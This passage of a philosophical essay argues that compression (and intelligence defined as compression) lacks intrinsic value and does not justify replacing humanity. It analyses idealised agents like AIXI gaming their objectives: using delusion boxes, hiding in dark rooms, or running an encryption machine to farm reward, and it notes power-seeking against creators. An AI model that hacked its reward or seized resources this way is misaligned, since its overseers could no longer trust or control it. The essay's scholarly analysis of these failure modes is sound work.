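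It allows, for example, the goal of Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore in order to be surprised. A reward for compression progress, like Schmidhuber's, could presumably be another. But someone would have to choose such a goal for the agent, because ξ does not contain one. Wyeth and Hutter are interested in other goals partly because an AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense. They would not have this worry if compressing well were enough to give an agent good goals.

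Even an agent with a goal faces a choice that its beliefs don't settle. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of the future. Researchers have often interpreted this as a chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter suggest it could equally mean complete ignorance of what comes next. They describe an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on.

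| Policy | Value if the history ends in death | Value if the end means ignorance, assuming the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Always take the risky action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The second column of values is higher for the risky action because the lowest possible reward in this environment is 1, so even the most pessimistic agent expects to keep receiving 1 per round. The best policy changes even though the hypotheses and their weights stay the same. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

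If intelligence includes having goals and achieving them, compression is only part of it. The Legg–Hutter measure defines intelligence in this broad sense, scoring agents by their rewards. A successionist can avoid the problem by using "intelligence" to mean prediction alone, but this makes it harder to believe that intelligence is good in itself, even as it makes it easier to believe that intelligence is compression. People who admire Marie Curie's intelligence usually admire what she set out to discover and how she went about it, not just the accuracy of her expectations. An argument equivocates if it relies on the broad sense to show that intelligence is good and on the narrow sense to show that it is compression.

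The narrow sense also has to cover a torturer who is very good at predicting what will hurt. Moore thought that a bad thing and an indifferent thing could form a whole much worse than the bad thing alone, and the torturer's cruelty combined with his skill at prediction seems to be such a whole. Someone who believes that prediction is good in itself could reply that the skill is a small good, far outweighed by the suffering it causes. AIXI's formula can't refute this reply, because it shows only that intelligence could be valuable without compression being valuable, not that compression has no value.

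### Why Hume's gap is not the flaw

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. The compression thesis is a claim about what is, so the three-step argument may seem to make the same mistake.

The argument doesn't derive value from facts alone, because all the value in its conclusion comes from its first premise, that intelligence is good. A similar argument about animals says that suffering is bad in itself and that lobsters suffer when cooks boil them alive, so something bad happens when cooks do this. A biologist could establish that the lobsters suffer without any view on ethics, and the conclusion would still follow from that fact together with the claim that suffering is bad.

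For the same reason, the compression thesis gives nobody a new reason to value anything. Someone indifferent to intelligence can accept the thesis and remain indifferent to compression, while someone who values intelligence learns only another name for it. If a museum discovers that its *Portrait of a Lady* is the same painting as a lost work called *The Duchess*, it has not gained a painting. Similarly, if the thesis is true, a successionist cannot count the value of a machine's intelligence and then add the value of its compression, because they are the same value.

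A new description can still change what people do, by helping them recognise something they value where they hadn't noticed it before. A thirsty climber who learns that snow is frozen water has found something to drink. Someone who values intelligence and learns that it is compression should look for intelligence wherever there is compression, including in almost every phone and computer.

### The file archiver

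An ordinary file archiver compresses data. If intelligence is compression, the archiver has a little intelligence, and if intelligence is intrinsically good, the archiver has a little intrinsic value. Most people would say it has no intrinsic value. They would be annoyed if it stopped working, but only because they use it.

At least one of three claims must therefore be false: that intelligence is intrinsically good, that it is compression, or that archivers have no intrinsic value. Which one a person should give up depends on how confident they are of each. Suppose someone is 99% sure that archivers have no intrinsic value. The other two claims together imply that archivers have intrinsic value, so this person can be at most 1% confident that both are true. If they also think there is a 50% chance that intelligence is compression, then learning that it is should leave them at most 2% confident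 that intelligence is intrinsically good. Proof of the compression thesis would give them a reason to stop valuing intelligence for its own sake rather than to start valuing compression.

One reply is that compression counts as intelligence only above some threshold. An archiver may not be even slightly intelligent, just as water at 60°C isn't slightly boiling. But a threshold measured in bits looks arbitrary. In 2024 the Hutter Prize had two winning entries, at about 112.6 million bytes in February and 110.8 million in September. If the threshold were 111 million bytes, only the September winner would have created something intrinsically valuable, though the two programs work in nearly the same way.

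A threshold can be vague and still mark a real difference, as the one between childhood and adulthood does. It would also be less arbitrary to draw the line where a program begins to represent the events a text describes, and not only its strings of characters. That line is plausible, but the number of bits doesn't determine where it falls. The value would depend on the kind of structure the program had found, and the short code would be a sign that it had found it.

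Another reply is that archivers do have intrinsic value, but too little for anyone to notice. Our intuitions about tiny quantities are unreliable, so it would be unsurprising if we mistook a very small value for none.

In the tests by Delétang and colleagues, LZMA2, an ordinary file compressor, saved about 84% as many bits on Wikipedia text as the language model Chinchilla 70B did. If value were proportional to bits saved, the file compressor would have about 84% as much value as the language model. One could argue that the last few bits are worth far more than the first, since they are the hardest to save and may require understanding. But then value would depend on how a program saved the bits, not only on how many it saved.

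Small values also add up. If each archiver had a millionth of a person's value, ten billion copies would together have as much value as 10,000 people, and deleting them all would be a catastrophe even if nobody needed them. A much smaller figure would avoid this result, but there is no obvious way to calculate the right one.

Moore's principle offers a way to avoid adding up the values of the parts. He thought a whole of great value could consist entirely of things that have no value in themselves. A mind could therefore be valuable even if it consisted of countless small acts of compression, each as worthless as an archiver's, and ten billion separate archivers could still be worth nothing because they do not form a mind. But this reply gives up the conclusion that compression is valuable in itself. Moore also held that if one instance of a kind of thing is good in itself, every instance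 is. If an archiver's compression has no value, then compression as such is not good in itself, and a successionist has to say which arrangements of it are.

### A good mind and a good thing

One can also argue from the value of minds to the value of compression without claiming that minds and compression are identical. A good mind finds patterns and so compresses well, just as a good knife cuts well. If compressing well is what makes a mind good, it may seem to follow that compression is good.

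Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) gives a reason to doubt that the value of intelligence passes to compression. It distinguishes predicative adjectives, like "red", from attributive ones, like "big". "This is a red book" can be divided into "this is a book" and "this is red". "This is a big flea" can't be divided into "this is a flea" and "this is big", because a flea is an animal, and a big flea would then be a big animal.

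He argues that "good" is attributive, meaning that the standard for calling something good depends on what kind of thing it is. If you see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyesight sees that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. You could not work out that it is a good car in the same way, because neither of you could tell that it was good without knowing what kind of thing it was.

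A thing can be good as one kind of thing and not as another. Geach observes that he can call a man a good burglar without commending him, and that a good chess move, though a human act, need not be a good human act. Similarly, a program may be a good compressor, and its compression may even make it a good mind, without making it a good colleague or a good influence. Sharpness makes a knife good, but that doesn't mean sharpness is good in itself or that the world would be better with more sharp things.

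Geach goes further. He writes that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad", only being a good or bad something. If he is right, "intelligence is intrinsically good" is as defective as "pleasure is good", which he rejects, and the three-step argument fails at its first step. But his view would also rule out much of what critics of successionism want to say. Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, although we can ask whether it was bad for a living organism or a bad act by his killers. By the same reasoning, nobody could call the end of humanity a bad event, but they could still call it bad for human beings.

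Many philosophers accept what Geach says about cars and fleas but think that "good" has a further use, as in "pleasure is good". The objection to arguing from good minds to good compression does not depend on whether they are right, because being good of its kind does not make a thing simply good.

### Compression as the aim of thought

Geach treats action differently. Calling something a good car influences only people who want a car, but everyone has to choose how to act. He concludes that calling a way of acting good or bad matters to anyone who acts, whatever they want. A supporter of compression could make a similar argument about thinking. If thinking is by its nature an attempt to compress, then everyone who thinks is already committed to compression, even those who say they don't value it.

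Philosophers call this strategy constitutivism because it derives standards from what constitutes an activity, or makes it the activity it is. Someone who pushes chess pieces around without aiming for checkmate isn't playing chess, so every player has a reason, as a player, to aim for it. Christine Korsgaard and J. David Velleman argue that action also has a constitutive aim. According to *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015), Korsgaard thinks that to act is to constitute oneself as an agent, whereas Velleman thinks that action aims at being intelligible.

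Velleman's version is more useful here because what is intelligible is usually easy to predict. Buckareff (2023), in *The Constitutive Aim of Inquiry*, illustrates this version with a man who wants a pint of ale. If he walks to a pub, his behaviour makes sense to him and to everyone else. If he knowingly walks to a café that serves only tea and coffee, it doesn't. An observer who knew what the man wanted might give the pub a probability of 90% and the café 1%, and would then need about 0.15 bits to record a walk to the pub and 6.6 bits for a walk to the café.

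Buckareff argues that inquiry, such as gathering evidence or designing experiments, has understanding as its constitutive aim. If comprehension is compression, as Chaitin says, then inquiry aims at compression. This would give inquirers a definite target. Velleman (1996) points out in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* that it is useless to tell hunters to look for "the quarry", or players to aim at "winning", unless they know what would count as either. Inquirers told to "use fewer bits" would know what counts as success, which they would not if told only to "think well".

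However, Buckareff's own example of inquiry doesn't fit this target well. A historian wants to know whether Rudolf Schnaubelt was responsible for the bomb that exploded in Chicago's Haymarket Square on 4 May 1886, and spends a day in an archive looking for evidence of where the police were standing. If she finds it, the day is a success, even if her notes are longer and no easier to summarise. A brief explanation that named the wrong man would be a failure, however many bits it saved, which counts against the reply that the new facts matter because they will eventually help her explain the rest of the evidence more briefly. Buckareff also accepts the common view that belief aims at truth, and a false belief can be part of a very short description of the evidence someone has.

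### "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent"

David Enoch's more general objection applies even if thought does aim at compression. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be constitutive of agency. When told that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent asks why he should act and says he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. One can similarly imagine a "shminker", who reasons much as other people do but does not care whether the results are short. If someone proves that only compressors really think, the shminker can give up the word "thinking" and continue reasoning as before.

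Enoch supports the objection by comparing agency to a game. If you are playing chess in a building that is about to collapse, advancing your rook may be the correct chess move, but you should leave. As Silverstein explains Enoch's point, the rules of chess give you a reason to act only if you have a reason to play. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch adds that a constitutive aim may be just as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. Such an aim can matter if we have an independent reason to be agents, but constitutivism can't supply that reason.

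The usual reply is that people can't stop being agents the way they can stop playing a game. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency is special because every other activity falls within it and because questioning it is itself an exercise of it. Someone can stop playing chess to consider whether chess is worthwhile, but considering whether agency is worthwhile involves weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent who joins the debate and demands reasons has therefore already become an agent.

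Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but thinks it a mistake to rely on the claim that agency is inescapable. People escape agency whenever they fall asleep. They may have to act to escape it deliberately, but a person also has to move around in an office to leave it, and that doesn't make the office a prison. Even if agency were inescapable, that wouldn't help much, because someone falling from a great height can't stop, and it would be absurd to conclude that he ought to be falling. Silverstein instead argues that questions about reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view, so constitutivism has no further question to answer.

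Philosophers still disagree about the shmagency objection. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents genuine reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) sides with Enoch, arguing that the usual defence of constitutivism overlooks shmagents who are outside agency when they consider whether to enter it.

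The view that thought aims at compression is in a weaker position than the views these philosophers defend. Flowerree argues in *Epistemic Schmagency?* that Enoch's objection succeeds against theories that base the standards of belief on the nature of belief, even if a theory based on agency can answer it. Questioning agency is already an exercise of agency, but an agent can ask whether to engage in a particular kind of thinking without already engaging in it. A novelist inventing a character or a parent daydreaming on a bus can sensibly ask why they should look for shorter descriptions, and the answer has to come from something else they care about.

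Even if the constitutivists are right that every thinker is bound to aim at compression, it would not follow that compression makes the world better, because the aim would be a standard for how to think. Every chess player has to aim at checkmate, but a world with more checkmates isn't better for that reason. On Velleman's theory, as Buckareff reports it, self-understanding governs the way people pursue health, friendship or art, and isn't a further goal behind them. Silverstein also notes that, by the standards of agency, a person should sometimes give up agency altogether, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. A thinker could therefore be fully committed to compressing well in her own thinking and have no reason to want more thinkers, or better compressors, to exist.

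## What a world with the most compression would contain

One way to test a proposed value is to imagine a powerful AI that optimizes for nothing else and work out what it would build. If the result seems worthless, the proposed value is either badly described or not a value. For compression, the result depends on whether the AI optimizes for a simple world, short encodings, progress in shortening them, or the ability to shorten them.

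### Blank data and dark rooms

An AI that wanted the world to have the shortest possible description would empty it, as far as physics allowed.

A short encoding requires an observer, and the observer can make its encoding shortest when its observations are completely predictable. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider agents modelled on AIXI that each have a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach its sensors. One of the agents earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will program the box to produce a predictable sequence, and so will no longer observe anything else.

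The agent would shut out the world long before it understood it. A predictor of this kind makes roughly −log₂ *p* errors before it learns an environment with prior probability *p*. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The agent would make about 50 errors before it became convinced that it has a box, but about 1,000 before it learned how its world works.

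Neuroscientists call a similar difficulty the dark-room problem. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, brains work to minimise surprise, roughly the number of bits needed to encode what the senses take in. Critics ask why, in that case, people don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have some further purpose.

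Friston's defenders answer that an observation is surprising only relative to what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that natural selection has given animals expectations consistent with staying alive, such as an aversion to dehydration, so most of them would find a dark room very surprising. If an animal assigns a 99% probability to eating each day, a day without food carries 6.6 bits of surprise and a day with food carries almost none. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that a creature trying to reduce its prediction errors over the long term has a reason to explore, and so to leave the room.

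These replies may well explain why animals avoid dark rooms, but they don't help someone who values short encodings. An animal can't choose the expectations it is born with, but an AI that wanted short encodings could build observers that expected only darkness. They would then need almost no bits to record a lifetime in a dark room. If nothing could ever disturb them, they would have no reason to explore either.

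Blank data still score highest if we count the bits an observer saves instead of the length of the encoding. A camera with a million pixels, at 24 bits per pixel and 50 frames a second, produces 1.2 billion bits a second. If it films a perfectly white wall, a description of a few hundred bits can replace nearly all of them. Compressing less than a thousandth of a second of this footage would save more than the 950,000 bits that the astronomer saved by discovering the law of the orbits. The best world by this measure would be full of cameras facing blank walls, or of computers storing zeros.

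### A billion zeros under a secret key

An agent rewarded for compression progress gains nothing from a blank wall, or from the static that can trap an agent rewarded for surprise. In 2009, Yudkowsky objected to Schmidhuber that an AI could earn this reward by building something that looks like static and then becomes as simple as a blank wall.

In his example, the AI builds a machine that picks a random cryptographic key and keeps it secret. It encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with the key and shows the AI the result, which looks random. Then the machine reveals the key, and the AI can suddenly compress the whole stream.

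Suppose the stream is a billion zeros and the key is 256 bits long. Many ciphers stretch the key into a long random-looking string and combine it with the message. When the message is all zeros, the result is just the random-looking string, so the machine is a pseudorandom generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the key stretches to *n* bits, the stretched string has a time-bounded entropy of at least

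n − 2 − nε

bits. Here ε is the largest advantage over guessing that any fast test could have in telling the string from coin tosses. For a secure cipher ε is tiny, so the AI needs about a billion bits to store the stream.

After the reveal, it needs only the 256-bit key, about 30 bits to state the number of zeros, and a program for the cipher, which might take 10,000 bits. In later rounds it already has the program and the number, so it adds only a new key to its records.

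| | Bits needed before the reveal | Bits needed after | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000,000,000 | 10,286 | 999,989,714 |
| Each later round | 1,000,000,000 | 256 | 999,999,744 |

Each round saves more than a thousand times as many bits as the law of the orbits did, so at one round per second, the AI would make the equivalent of about 90 million such discoveries a day. It would never get bored, because it can't predict the next key from the earlier ones. It also wouldn't run out of space, even if it followed Schmidhuber's advice never to throw data away, because the keys for a million rounds fit into 32 megabytes.

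The newer version of the theory has the same problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber count the size of the observer's model as well as the data it encodes, but the model grows by only a few hundred bits per round. They also say that a new object is most interesting to an observer when it allows a shorter description of what the observer has already stored. The key does this, since its 256 random bits have no pattern of their own but shorten the AI's records by almost a billion bits.

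### Why the ideal measure shows no gain

The stream's Kolmogorov complexity is the same before and after the reveal. A program of about 10,286 bits could always produce the stream, and Kolmogorov complexity depends on which programs exist, not on which ones an observer has found. Limiting the program's running time makes no difference. As Finzi and colleagues point out, the program that stretches the key is fast, so even the time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the key plus a constant. Finding the key is the hard part. There are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and a computer that tried a billion billion every second would take more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

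A supporter of compression progress might therefore propose the ideal measure, which gives the machine no credit, but that measure would give Kepler no credit either. Brahe's records of the planets had a short description before anyone knew Kepler's laws, so Kepler's discovery of that description did not change their Kolmogorov complexity. Any measure that gives credit for discoveries has to depend on what the observer has managed to find, and the machine exploits that dependence.

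Looks analyses a similar example, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. An observer stores a long sequence from a random-number program, then looks up the short seed that produced it. Looks shows that the gain depends on how the observer counts computing time. If time isn't counted, learning the seed gains nothing, because the observer could instead store the beginning of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that beginning, which takes up about as much space as the seed. If the penalty for time grows only with its logarithm, learning a 256-bit seed shortens the description from about 264 bits to 256.

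Neither case helps Schmidhuber, as Looks recognises, because compression progress is meant for observers with too little computing power to try every seed. Looks suggests weighting the data in advance, giving no weight to progress on random-looking sequences and some to progress on books or human faces. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical.

The weights would exclude the machine, but they would also largely determine what is valuable. Looks holds that people's interest in music and mathematics is grounded in embodied experience, and that only this makes such data worth compressing. If so, faces and music matter to people for reasons other than compression, which is just one way of engaging with them. Someone who thought compression was good in itself would have to explain why saving a billion bits on one kind of data is worth nothing.

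Looks also cautions that the timing of compression progress matters. Experiments suggest that people discount a reward *t* days away by dividing it by roughly 1 + *t*. Someone who does this prefers 15 points in twelve days to 10 points in ten days, since 15/13 is more than 10/11. Ten days later, the 10 points are available immediately and the 15 points, still two days away, are worth only 15/3, or 5, so the person switches to the smaller reward. Looks concludes that people prefer experiences that control the pace of discovery, even if another source would give them more compression progress in total. For example, a detective novel is less satisfying if one reads the last page first. If Looks is right, the total number of bits saved is a poor measure even of the pleasure that Schmidhuber wanted to explain.

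### Can a better rule exclude the machine?

A natural objection is that the AI cheats by planting its own surprise. Laurent Orseau, who designs idealised knowledge-seeking agents, makes a related point in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013). He says an agent can fake a reward by tampering with its surroundings but can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would plant.

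This would be a good answer if the AI chose the key, but in Yudkowsky's example the machine chooses it, and the AI doesn't know it until the reveal. Orseau is right that the AI learns only 256 bits per round, but compression progress counts the billion bits saved. The AI doesn't have to build the machine either, since a person could give it one. If we refused to count surprises that an observer arranged, we would also have to exclude those of physicists who build particle colliders to see what happens.

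The reveal isn't essential either. Suppose the machine uses keys in which only 40 bits are random and the rest are zeros. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can find the right one in about 18 minutes at most. The AI would then have worked out the hidden pattern for itself, but it would still be doing something pointless.

Another proposal is to count only regularities found in nature. This rules out the machine, but also music, novels and much of mathematics, which Schmidhuber wanted the theory to explain. Even then, a law that one observer has learned is still new to another, so an AI maximizing natural compression progress could create an endless supply of beginners, teach each of them the same law, and replace them as soon as they had learned it. A defender could count only the first discovery of each law, but then a child who works out why the moon has phases would achieve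 nothing of value, because someone else had already worked it out.

The most promising reply is that almost anything looks absurd when an AI maximises it and ignores everything else. An AI that cared only about happiness might fill the universe with tiny, identical, blissful minds, but few people would conclude that happiness isn't good. Yudkowsky (2011) himself argues in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that no simple design will make a superintelligent AI turn out well, and that a wise strategy would have it learn and inherit human values in detail. Someone could accept all this and still value compression as one good among many.

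This reply is right that a limit on how much compression counts would solve the problem of an AI running the machine forever, but even a single run is a counterexample to the claim that compression progress is good in itself. If the machine runs once in an otherwise normal world and then breaks, the claim implies that something good has happened, and that as far as compression goes it is a thousand times better than discovering the law of the orbits. Most people would say that nothing worthwhile has happened. Happiness passes the same test, because one more happy afternoon does seem to make the world slightly better.

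A defender could insist that the single round of the machine has a little value, which other goods normally outweigh. That is consistent, but it is hard to justify why the value would be small. If a discovery in astronomy is valuable because of the bits it saves, one round can't be worth only a little. If most of the discovery's value comes from something else, such as an understanding of the planets, then compression explains little of what we care about in science.

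### Agents that seek knowledge

Orseau's own work suggests replacing compression progress with the pursuit of knowledge. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, so it needs no teacher or external reward. The agent starts with every program that might describe its environment and tries to rule out as many as it can.

This agent has no lasting use for a delusion box. In the earlier example, the environments with a box had a combined prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The agent can at most rule out the environments without a box by feeding itself made-up observations, so the combined prior probability of those that remain can't fall below 2⁻⁵⁰. It can bring that probability down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the prior probability of the true environment, by exploring the world outside. Ring and Orseau compared this knowledge-seeking agent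 with agents that seek rewards, a fixed goal or correct predictions, and found that only the knowledge seeker would avoid using the box constantly.

However, the original agent works only if the world contains no randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts it from telling environments apart. Every coin toss rules out half of the programs that list particular outcomes, so the agent treats each toss as a discovery and can toss coins forever.

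Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs. Let w(ν) be the probability the agent gives to hypothesis ν before an observation *e*, and w(ν | e) the probability it gives afterwards. The agent then seeks the largest expected value of:

information gain = Σ w(ν | e) · log₂( w(ν | e) / w(ν) ), summed over all hypotheses ν

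If a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the agent learns which from the first toss, gaining one bit of information, and gains nothing from later tosses. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, each toss is as surprising as the one before, but the agent gains no information because its beliefs about how the coin works don't change. Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take.

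They also prove that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau connects this result to dark rooms in the interview. An agent whose only goal was to predict its future perfectly might jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to that move because it would learn nothing in the trap.

The encryption machine would hold the agent's attention only briefly. The agent could learn how the cipher works and that the machine picks keys at random. After that, each new key would be like another toss of a fair coin.

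| What the agent seeks | Dark room | Static | Encryption machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short encodings | Stays | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Compression progress, with limited computing | Leaves | Ignores it | Runs it forever |
| Ruling out environments (Orseau) | Leaves | Watches it forever | Prefers static |
| Information gain (Orseau and colleagues) | Leaves | Ignores it | Loses interest once it understands the machine |

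Part of this success comes from comparing unequal agents. The knowledge-seeking agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power, and Looks showed that the trick fails against an observer with enough computing power to try every seed. Nobody has shown that a practical version could always tell new knowledge from a puzzle that merely takes a long time to solve. Still, whatever the agent's computing power, information gain has the advantage of rewarding it for what it learns about how the machine works, regardless of how many bits of stored data this lets it compress.

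Knowledge seeking has other drawbacks as a value. The agent can gain only a limited amount of knowledge. If the true environment has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent gains 1,000 bits by becoming certain of it, and is then indifferent to everything that happens. Before then, it would be willing to run a cruel experiment if it expected to learn more from it than from a harmless one.

Thorough exploration can also be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible reward in any computable environment. It shows that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid this, because a destroyed agent learns nothing, but it can avoid only the dangers it foresees.

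Valuing information gain is also different from valuing compression. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the two overlap but differ, partly because information gain usually ignores the length of the observer's model. An agent that learned everything about its world and recorded it at great length would have gained as much information as one that recorded it in a few lines.

### Whether every formula has an absurd maximum

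The remaining possibility is to value the ability to shorten encodings, whether or not anyone uses it. An AI that wanted as much of this ability as possible would build computers. The computing time of Hutter's computable agent AIXI*tl* doubles whenever it considers programs one bit longer. If the AI's computing needs grew the same way, it would have to double the amount of matter it had turned into computers for each extra bit of program length. The computers could all stand idle, because they wouldn't need to compress anything.

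A 2026 essay against successionism predicts results of this kind. It argues that technologists keep choosing a scientific term, such as complexity, as the source of all value without checking what would maximise it. Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, and a dispersed cloud of gas has the highest entropy. Negentropy, the opposite of entropy, is greatest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. The essay also argues that "intelligence" seems a better choice only because nobody can define it mathematically, and that intelligence, once defined, would probably have an equally silly maximum.

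The compression thesis supplies a definition, so we can use it to test this prediction. The prediction holds for all four senses of compression. Depending on the sense, maximizing compression leads to an empty world, an observer in a dark room, a machine that hides and reveals keys, or a universe of idle computers. Of these, only the machine takes much ingenuity to think of.

The essay's claim is harder to assess for definitions of intelligence that include goals. Legg and Hutter's measure looks sensible, since the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, would learn to do well in a huge range of environments. But Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent like AIXI would use a delusion box to give itself the maximum reward forever. If it expected an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it would switch by the time it was two-thirds sure that the box existed. Its behaviour would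 then be as empty as staying in a dark room.

The essay gives a few examples rather than a proof, so some other formula might avoid the tricks above. Information gain comes closest, since none of them works against its idealised form. But an agent that maximised it would end up with complete knowledge and no preference about what else the world contained, so a successionist who adopted it would still need other values to decide what the world should be like after that.

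## Whether valuing compression would favour replacing humanity

Someone could reject the encryption machine and still think that ordinary compression, such as an astronomer's discovery of a law, has some value in itself. If machines will compress better than people, whether this view implies that they should replace us depends on how one adds up compression across many minds.

### Three ways of counting

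The astronomer in the earlier example reduced a million-bit table to 50,000 bits. Suppose a machine then finds a 40,000-bit description, and its owners make a million copies of the machine, each with the same table and description. One could measure compression by the total number of bits all these minds save, by the length of the best description anyone has reached, or by progress, meaning the number of bits each step cuts from the best description.

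| Event | Total bits saved | Best description | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The astronomer finds the law | 950,000 | 50,000 bits | 950,000 bits |
| One machine improves on it | 1,910,000 | 40,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| The owners make a million copies | 960,001,910,000 | 40,000 bits | 0 |
| The astronomer dies | 960,000,960,000 | 40,000 bits | 0 |

The copies multiply the total by about half a million but add nothing to the other two counts.

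The total is the only one of the three that would be higher in the long run without humans. The astronomer's death lowers the total by 950,000 bits, but if the energy and materials that kept her alive can run one more copy of the machine, the copy adds 960,000. Someone who cared only about the total would therefore want to replace her, and would later want to replace the machine with a more efficient one.

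People and machines may not compete for resources at first. In a 2012 essay on the singularity, a hypothetical explosion in technological progress, Hutter considers two ways machine intelligence could grow. Machines might turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, or turn more and more matter into computers. In the second case, he expects people outside the machine world to lose the competition for resources and eventually have nowhere left to flee. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes the essay in *Hutter on Singularity*, replies that a faster economy need not quickly displace a slower one. Farmers soon took over foragers' land, but industry has not taken over most farmland. A commenter answers that AIs doubling in number every year would outnumber people 100,000 to one after fifty years, and that they might want to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes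 metal.

Hanson's reply is about what is likely to happen. It would not reassure anyone who feared what people who value total compression would try to bring about, since they would want computers on the farmland whether or not the machines needed the land.

If only the best description matters, one excellent machine and a backup are enough. Keeping people alive would hinder compression only while the resources they use could help to shorten the record further. After that, their survival would make no difference.

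Hutter similarly predicts that people will value each life less once minds can be copied as easily as software, just as players take risks in a game because they can start again. He suggests that it may be ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill AIs that are abundant or have backups. This reasoning doesn't favour replacing humanity, because a person has no backup. If scarcity makes a life more valuable, human lives would be worth more than those of machines that anyone could copy. Hutter also doesn't derive any of this from the value of compression, and in the same essay he calls what is desirable "necessarily subjective".

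Compression progress gives people a role as long as they can still discover something, but it eventually runs out if the world's laws are finite. Knowledge-seeking agents face the same limit, because they start with a finite amount of uncertainty to remove. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, use this limit to prove that an idealised agent gradually stops exploring, because there is "only finite information to gain". The encryption machine escapes the limit on compression progress by supplying endless artificial puzzles, so the limit applies only if progress is restricted to discoveries about the world's laws.

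Suppose a million bits of compression progress remain, and people would need 10,000 years to make it while machines would need 100. Replacing people with machines would bring the same discoveries sooner, but it wouldn't add any. Human survival would reduce the value achieved only if earlier discoveries were worth more, or if people were likely to die out before they finished. Even then, the machines could do the work while humanity survived.

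### People as something to compress

People might matter as data to a system that values compression. Human lives mix regularity with surprise, which an observer needs to make progress in compression, and Schmidhuber expects some machines to stay interested in life for this reason.

The data would also be hard to replace. In *Computation and Civilization*, Charles Bennett (2013), a physicist at IBM and not the Bennett who argues for weak hypotheses, estimates how much of what happens on Earth leaves a lasting trace. About a billion heavy users of digital technology together record roughly 10²¹ bits a year, while each square metre of the planet's surface sends about 10³⁰ bits a year into space as heat. For example, a raindrop leaves a mark in the mud, and the next rain washes it away unless someone photographs it or it fossilises. By then, the light that carried its image is too far away to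 catch. If humanity disappeared, machines would therefore have only a tiny sample of human life to study.

This gives machines a reason to observe people, but only a weak reason to keep them alive. A film of the Earth's surface with millimetre and millisecond resolution would take about 10¹⁶ bits per square metre per year. Bennett calculates that newly formed rock could in principle store about a million times as much. Machines with such a film could go on studying humanity long after it had died out. They would also have no further reason to observe anyone whose life they had learned to predict, so a contented person with fixed habits would have less protection than an eccentric.

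Someone who wants the world to have a short description has a reason to object to people, because their unpredictable choices make that description longer. If eight billion people each make one unpredictable yes-or-no choice a day, they add a gigabyte a day that no compressor can shorten. But machines that did anything unpredictable would add bits too, so this reasoning favours an empty world over one in which machines replace people.

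### Valuing the continuation of human history

Bennett also invented logical depth, a measure that gives human history more weight. It is roughly the computing time needed to produce an object from a nearly shortest description. A string of a million 1s is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A random string is also shallow, since its shortest description is the string itself and a program only has to copy it. A genome is deep because its most plausible explanation is a very long process of evolution.

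*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines depth exactly. An object has depth *d*, with *s* bits of significance, if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than the program's own shortest description, so any quicker explanation contains at least *s* bits of unnecessary assumptions. Fast processes are very unlikely to make shallow things deep, and copying hardly changes depth. Adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient greatly increases the depth of the contents, but the billions of bacteria that grow from it add little.

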